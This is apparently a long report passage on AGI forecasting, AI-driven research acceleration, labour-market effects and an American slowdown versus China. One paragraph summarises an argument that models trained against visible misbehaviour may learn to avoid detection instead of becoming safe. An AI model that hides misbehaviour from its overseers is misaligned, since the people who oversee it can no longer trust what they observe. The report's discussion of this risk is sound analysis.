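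*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of this report for RAND, an American research organization, and the researchers checked and revised the text. They find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. They consider this shift fairly robust but put little trust in any particular year. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly.

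### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend is in METR's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. According to METR's 2025 summary of the paper, length matters because AI agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

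To find a model's horizon, researchers time people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If the horizon is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that an employer could leave the model alone for a week, since it would fail at half of such tasks.

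The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and has grown faster since. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts it at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about 10 times a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

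This method has passed one recent test. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that models would reach week-long projects in late 2026 or early 2027 on the faster trend, and only in the late 2020s on the slower one. The faster trend proved accurate, at least on METR's tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. There was no sign of a slowdown by November. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so models would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 on the faster trend and in early 2030 on the slower one.

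But the measurement is becoming less certain as it becomes more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the test's range, and researchers have to guess it by extrapolating. Longer tasks would help, but researchers would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one or estimate how long the experts would take.

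A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 may reflect models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. This can't explain the growth from hours to a week, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

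Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of extra capability, in the way that one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. A chart can therefore show that models are improving, but not whether capability is growing exponentially or levelling off.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's longest-running tests use tasks that a computer can score, which are also the easiest kind for companies to train models on. In November METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

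OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

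We can roughly compare OpenAI's results with METR's chart if typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take three and six hours. Fitting the same curve to these figures gives a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, but it is about a seventeenth as long. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would need another 20 months to reach week-long research tasks.

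Reliability improved much less. On the same curve, the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Ramez Naam emphasizes this slow growth in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that real work at OpenAI and Google is falling further behind the forecasts. He is right that METR's chart exaggerates what a company can safely hand over to AI. But in OpenAI's figures, agents' success rates still at least doubled in seven months.

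### What experts and crowds expect

Surveys can cover questions for which no trend line exists. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median date had been 2060 a year earlier, so the forecast is not very stable. The wording of the question shifts the date even more. When researchers were asked when machines would fully automate all jobs, their median date was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap makes sense, because employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

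The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts so that it can compare their forecasts with events. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be about as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century". The experts disagreed widely about particular achievements, such as whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

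*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI used AI in 2026 to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Even if that proof wins a prize, it won't show that the cautious experts were wrong to say 30%, because events with a 30% chance often happen. Judging whether a panel is too cautious requires comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of many such questions.

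Older predictions suggest that expertise does little to improve AI forecasts. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and that people tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. While those forecasts tended to overestimate the pace of progress, more recent errors have mostly been underestimates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's staff did not expect AI to speed up AI research substantially in 2026. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below METR's later estimate of about 2 times.

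Crowds have brought their forecasts forward even more than experts have. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But to score these forecasts, the website has to define AGI by a specific list of tests. A system may pass them before it can do most people's work, so the dates tend to be earlier than in surveys. Metaculus users have a good record on precise, short-term questions, but that skill may not carry over to AGI. In one tournament, expert forecasters and AI specialists still disagreed greatly about the risks of AI after months of discussion.

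### Does AI research by AI sustain itself?

A third method models the causes of progress. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, start with three long-running trends. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power about 3 times as productive. Together these give

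1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10 times a year. After a decade, companies would have the equivalent of 10 billion times as much computing power for AI.

Small errors in the yearly growth rate become enormous over a decade. If the true rate were fivefold or twentyfold a year instead of tenfold, the two results would differ by a factor of about a million after ten years. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a median forecast may give a government very little information. Nobody knows how computing power will translate into ability either. If each step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear progress.

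Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known of this kind, estimates when companies will be able to afford as much computation as a human brain might need to learn. Its central estimate was about 2050, but updating the model with more recent data gives about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and modest changes to them can shift the date by decades.

These models become harder still when AI does some of the research. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

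12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Ability would in theory become infinite in five years, but shortages of chips, data or good ideas would end the process long before that. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the one before, because good ideas were getting harder to find, AI would keep improving but more and more slowly. The dispute is over which case is closer to the truth.

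Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how quickly AI can replace human researchers. Under many assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to do all of it in only a few years. But the result depends mainly on the assumed rate of automation, and no independent team has systematically tested the model.

The most detailed direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff examine its internal data and interview its researchers for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (statistical range 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

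METR also asked the researchers how productive they felt. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this figure very weak evidence. It had good reason for doubt, since experienced programmers using AI tools in an earlier METR experiment were 19% slower but believed they had been 20% faster. A researcher may also do one part of the job much faster but still wait as long as before for an experiment to finish.

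The estimate of 1.9 also depends on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models are strongest at these.

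Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. Withholding them is sensible if the acceleration is real, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

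An acceleration of this kind could be a one-time increase in speed. If new tools doubled the speed of research and then improved no further, progress would continue at the new speed. Companies may also need ever more automation just to maintain their current pace as problems get harder. To show that the process sustains itself, researchers would need evidence that AI's own contributions keep increasing the speed-up.

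METR thinks AI's share of the speed-up has grown over time and, with little confidence, saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz calculates that simply extending the trend could bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. But both Anthropic and OpenAI still use AI mainly to assist people, and agents remain weak at judging which research direction to take. The evidence supports an acceleration that is possibly growing, but it is too recent to show whether AI research can sustain itself without people.

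Even so, companies may reach their own warning levels before anyone settles that question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Scenarios and the arithmetic of long stories

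A scenario can include things that trends and surveys leave out, such as a theft of model weights or an argument in the White House. *AI 2027* combines such events with numerical forecasts, so readers can check some of its predictions. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI from around 2027 to around 2030. Events in 2026 made the original schedule look less far-fetched, and Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of that schedule.

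The comparison is less favourable when both figures measure the same thing. In the scenario, AI speeds up only the half of progress that comes from better algorithms, so a multiplier of m makes overall progress (1 + m)/2 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up that METR found, it makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, which implies a multiplier of 2.6. The same calculation with METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives a multiplier of about 1.6. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so either result for October 2026 is roughly on schedule. Both results may be slightly too low because the calculation ignores any help AI gave before October 2025. The scenario's forecasts have been less accurate for long tasks in real research, where Naam's criticism is strongest.

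A few accurate numbers don't make the rest of a story likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Each step sounds likely, yet the story as a whole would probably be wrong. A vivid story can also make people forget this, because every added detail makes it easier to imagine but less probable.

But the steps are often connected. If AI takes over most research, theft of the best model and a military crisis both become more likely. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 50% chance.

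Different scenarios can also lead to the same outcome. If six independent routes to a disaster each had an 11% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 50%. Real routes are seldom independent, because most of the fast ones require rapid progress in AI and would all fail if progress stalled. Still, a disaster may happen even if the details of every published scenario are wrong.

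Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* defends its scenario by arguing that the main process could occur in many settings, even though the details are "very unlikely" to match the future. In this process, companies train their models to stop visible misbehaviour, and recorded incidents become rarer, but nobody can tell whether the models have become safe or learned to avoid detection. The argument doesn't depend on whether the first incident involves a trading program or a research assistant.

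Each required step lowers a plan's odds of success more than it lowers the odds of a predicted disaster, because a plan usually fails if it loses an essential step, while a disaster can still happen by another route. Plan A needs both governments to agree, inspectors to find nearly all the chips, and the deal to last until researchers solve alignment.

The Government Office for Science doesn't assign probabilities to its AI scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, it chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Its team discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Civil servants can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in all five futures. But including one extreme scenario among the five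 doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of happening.

### From capability to disruption

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, when organisations use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. So even a perfect forecast of capability would leave much of the disruption uncertain, as the government's five scenarios for 2030 illustrate.

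| What AI can do in 2030 | Scenario | What happens to society |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Few organisations adopt AI widely, job losses stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most harms |
| The same | Open Frontier | Many organisations adopt AI, job losses are considerable, and security measures struggle |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | Labour markets adapt, many new roles appear, and systems are mostly secure |
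| The same | Transformation Economy | Job losses are widespread, and most profits go abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Job losses are widespread, and misaligned AI poses severe risks |

AI causes more disruption in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, even though it is less capable. Disruption can depend as much on how widely people can obtain powerful models, how well security works and how employers use AI as on how capable AI is. A dangerous model can do harm before employers adopt it, so an early date for AGI is stronger evidence of danger to physical safety than of a collapse in livelihoods.

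Disruption could also arrive without AGI, because existing abilities keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. Even if models stopped improving, many more companies and criminals could afford to do what only the richest laboratories can do now.

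### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AGI may help bring it about. Investors who think AGI is near pay for more data centres, and governments that fear losing a race speed up their own projects. Moore's Law had a similar effect. It began as an observation about how quickly chips improved, but chip companies then planned around it because they expected their rivals to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

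A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI development and no takeover followed, the forecast would look wrong even though it had been useful. AI forecasts are harder to grade than weather forecasts because a missed date may mean either that the forecaster misunderstood the technology or that people acted on the warning. The reaction to a forecast could also be harmful. Jedlička compares it with a bank run, and Aguirre fears a preventive war.

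Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. A government can ask when AGI would arrive if companies kept racing, and when it would arrive if the law required a 90-day wait after each new model. Comparing the answers would show how the law was likely to change the timing. The Government Office for Science takes a step in this direction by leaving British policy out of its scenarios, so that officials can test different policies against them.

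Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. The first could happen soon. METR's horizon reached about one working week in November 2026, and at the current rate it would pass two weeks by March 2027, although the models would still fail about half the tasks of that length.

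## What is happening to work and incomes

By mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, the American economy showed no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The one warning was that people in their early twenties were finding fewer openings in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible and how many other workers it will affect by 2030.

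One reason for the calm is that firms were still using AI for very little of their work. In a Census Bureau survey in late 2025, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, reported using it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, but warn that a firm may use AI for only a few tasks. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it about a tenth of the time for those tasks. By these estimates, AI took part in about 1.4% of all work.

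### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over.

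Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with what they would have had if they had kept pace, young people in exposed occupations had

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

times as many jobs, a shortfall of 19%. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

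Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of laying off those they had. The harm is easy to miss because layoff figures don't include graduates who never get a first job. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people hand whole tasks to the model from those where they work through tasks with its help. Employment among young people fell mainly in occupations where users hand tasks over. Where people mostly worked with AI, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. One possible explanation is that models are good at applying what textbooks and written procedures teach, which is most of what a new graduate knows, but weaker at the judgement people develop on the job.

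Even if AI caused the whole gap, its effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs are the difference between growth of 10% and a fall of 11%, so they amount to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012,

or about 12 jobs in every 1,000. American payrolls lost more than 240 in every 1,000 in the first four years of the Depression. But the loss falls entirely on people at the start of their careers, and if firms stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff.

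### Remote work, education or AI?

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists may therefore have blamed AI for damage that remote work caused. Managers can't easily supervise or teach trainees remotely, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced people.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations, relative to barely exposed ones. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but most of the effect of AI disappeared. They estimate that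 about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior workers by 2025, relative to carpenters, who can't work from home.

The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Its explanation is that remote work split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, 2026).

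Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the remote-work explanation against their payroll records. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and adjusting for remote work reduced this gap only to 15 points. The pattern also appeared in occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams may disagree partly because Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers mainly by the position they fill, using online CVs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

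Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halved. When they also adjusted for remote work and interest rates, it fell to 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. But AI may harm graduates because it can do what they learned at university. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

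The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to others by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. That reversal doesn't explain the remaining drop of roughly 17 points, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilised.

ADP's clients may also differ from other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 points in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that Danish records show a similar decline among young workers, but that the decline doesn't track which firms adopted AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their own findings, Brynjolfsson and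 colleagues accept that they can't yet say how much of the gap AI caused.

Both teams have some connection to companies with a stake in the answer. The evidence on how people use AI comes from Anthropic. Lambert and Schindler received funding from the Ellison Institute of Technology, where Schindler works. Its founder, Larry Ellison, also founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to AI developers. Other researchers can test the findings with different data, so these connections are not a reason to dismiss them. The safest reading is that the market for entry-level office work has weakened and that AI is a plausible contributor, probably alongside remote work.

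### How automation becomes unemployment

Korinek and colleagues modeled how far the trouble could spread by 2030. Their model divides workers into two groups. "Cognitive" workers, about 62% of the total, do managerial, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else does work that AI doesn't directly affect in the model, such as building or cooking. The researchers ran the model with three sets of assumptions, without saying how likely each one is.

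| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
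| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the modest case, AI takes part in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of all work. Half of that work passes from people to machines, but firms create one new task for people for every two they automate. The net share of work that people lose is

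0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.01,

or 1%. In the extreme case, firms create no new tasks to make up for the automated ones, and the loss is

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 × (1 − 0) = 0.27,

or 27%.

The gains in output depend on some of the same numbers. Productivity gains enter the model as logarithms, so 35% becomes 0.30 and 123% becomes 0.80. Labour receives 60% of national income, so overall productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.7% in the modest case and 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 14% in the extreme one. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment and computing power.

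A richer economy needs more builders and cooks, so there is work for displaced office workers, but they take time to find it. In the modest case, few people have to change occupation, and they do so as easily as people do now, so unemployment rises only from 3.8% to 3.9%. In the extreme case, the model assumes that looking for work outside one's field is less than a quarter as effective as usual, because so many people are searching at once for jobs that employers have barely begun to create. More than one in six cognitive workers is then unemployed.

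Cognitive workers could instead bear the same loss through lower pay. The extreme case assumes that pay moves about halfway each year towards the level at which everyone could find work. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would not fall much, but 24% of cognitive workers would be out of work. If it adjusted immediately, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI, a drop that a government could miss if it watched only the unemployment rate.

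The modest case is clearly not severe disruption. In the substantial case, workers' share of income falls by about four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. But unemployment stays far below its May 2009 level of 9.4%. Korinek and colleagues think the American labour market has absorbed changes of that size before.

The extreme case is much closer to severe. Unemployment would be higher than in 2009, though less than half its 1933 level. GDP would grow by 40% between mid-2026 and 2030, while total income from work would grow by only about 7%, much as it would have without AI. Incomes would follow the pattern of Engels' pause in Britain, but much faster. That pause lasted sixty years and left workers' share of national income roughly unchanged, whereas in this case the share would fall by a quarter.

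The model may still understate the harm. Office workers who lose their pay would spend less, and other businesses might then lay off staff, but the model leaves out such a slump. It also excludes rapid advances in robotics, which could automate the jobs that displaced workers move into. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

But the extreme case requires demanding assumptions. AI would have to go from taking part in about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The lack of major disruption in 2026 doesn't rule this out, because almost all the difference between the three cases appears after 2027. When the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the answers into the model, the median results were close to the substantial case.

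Anthropic could benefit from dramatic forecasts, because they suggest its products will be very valuable. Its chief executive, Amodei, said in 2025 that AI might push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Only the extreme case falls in that range. The working paper gives the economists' own views and publishes every assumption, so sceptics can change the numbers and see how the results change.

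### Lower and higher estimates

Economists outside the AI industry have produced much smaller figures. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, from the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even Korinek and colleagues' modest case reaches 1.6% by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because he thinks most of the tasks exposed to AI are either worth little or too hard to automate reliably. If these estimates are right, AI will barely change total employment, but workers will also gain little from it. The estimates would be too low if AI soon became reliable enough to take over more valuable work.

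Sytsma (2025) reaches far higher figures in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND. He compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them and copy itself. In the Tool World, the number of human researchers limits growth, and AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year. In the Agent World, companies can turn computing power into more workers and researchers, so new ideas arrive faster. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's help with research adds little by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take years to affect the economy.

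Sytsma ran many simulations from 2025 to 2045. On average, the Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster and ended up with an economy between three and four times as large. But a small number of simulations with explosive growth raise that average. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points, and

1.026²⁰ ≈ 1.67,

so a more typical Agent World would be about two-thirds larger than the Tool World after twenty years.

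This comparison gives a rough estimate of the growth the world would lose under Aguirre's proposal to stop at Tool AI. On Sytsma's figures, the safety and other benefits of stopping would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for that loss. Someone who believes that autonomous AI could cause human extinction might easily think they are worth that much. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and leaves out the cost of the transition and how the gains are shared, so his model doesn't show whether workers would be better off. RAND's donors include several philanthropists who also fund research on catastrophic AI risk, so a finding that autonomous AI would bring huge gains doesn't obviously suit them.

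Most economists expect something between these extremes. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was an unremarkable 2.5%. Even if progress were rapid, the experts expected AI to remove only about 10 million Americans from the workforce by 2050. Many cited slow adoption, on which Narayanan and Kapoor also base their argument. The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how capable AI would become, so faster AI progress won't settle the dispute.

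### Whether help could arrive in time

Governments could afford to compensate cognitive workers even in the extreme case. The economy's total gain would be almost three times what those workers lost. Payments worth about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off than without AI.

Collecting the money would be harder. Nearly all the gain would go to the owners of capital, whose income would rise by 81%, and existing taxes often favour spending on machines over staff. Korinek and colleagues point out that most people who lost work to Chinese imports were not fully compensated. Compensation could also use up more of the gain, reaching 84% if AI replaced many workers but saved firms less money, and if new equipment was scarce.

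Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference. Under a scheme that covered half the loss, a clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied an American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, comparing people just on either side of an eligibility cutoff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised total earnings by more than $18,000 per worker, and paid for itself. Congress could extend this approach to workers displaced by AI fairly quickly because it has already been tried. But wage insurance helps only people who find another job, and jobs would be hard to find in the extreme case.

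Wage insurance would also miss graduates who have never had a job, for whom the warning signs are clearest, because they have no previous wage to insure. Subsidies for employers who take on trainees would reach them more directly, whether AI or remote work caused the problem. If remote work is mainly to blame, better supervision might help at little public cost. In one experiment that Lambert and Schindler describe, a single office day a month made remote staff more productive.

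About 72% of the economists surveyed supported retraining, compared with 37% for a universal basic income and 14% for a government job guarantee. The general public supported all three. Retraining suits a gradual change, in which a bookkeeper has time to learn a new trade and can see which trades are growing. It would be much less useful if millions of office workers needed new skills within two or three years and AI might learn those skills first.

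Direct payments can start much sooner. During the Covid pandemic, the American government sent money to most households within weeks of approving it, so the main delay would be getting political approval. Permanent payments, such as the citizens' dividend in *AI 2040*, could prevent poverty even if employment never recovered, but recipients would depend on the politicians who set the amount.

Capital accounts would give people more independence by making them part-owners of the machines. Korinek and colleagues mention "universal basic capital" as one possibility. But at the 8.3% return on capital in their extreme case, an account would need about $120,000 to pay $10,000 a year. Giving that much to every American adult at once would cost roughly as much as the US economy produces in a year, so accounts that began with small deposits would provide little income by 2030.

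Korinek and colleagues expect the data to show within a year or two which of their cases is closest to reality. A government that waited until 2028 to find out would have less than two years to act before the extreme case reached its 2030 figures. It could instead pass a law now that starts payments automatically if unemployment among office workers exceeds a chosen level. Such a law would cost little if AI had modest effects. It would also need to track pay and the hiring of young people, because employers can cut both without laying anyone off.

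## Whether a slowdown would hold

Slower AI development would give governments more time to help displaced workers, but only if the slowdown lasted. A rival country might continue at full speed, or secretly break an agreement to slow down. Even if every government complied, training advanced AI might become cheap enough for small groups to do unnoticed.

### If the United States slowed down alone

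In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concluded that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead of China. It was examining an assumption that opponents of an American slowdown usually make, that China would keep going at its present speed and take the lead.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models privately before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. But these figures describe the gap when both sides are moving fast. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that governments should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, since some of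 China's progress comes from American models.

Much of that help comes through distillation, in which developers prompt one model and train another on its answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid rivals from distilling theirs. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five companies had collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation can be very effective. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from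 14.6% to 45.8%.

ChinaTalk takes its main estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, then

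lead without distillation = 3.25 × log₂ R months.

This makes it possible to estimate what American companies would lose by giving up computing power.

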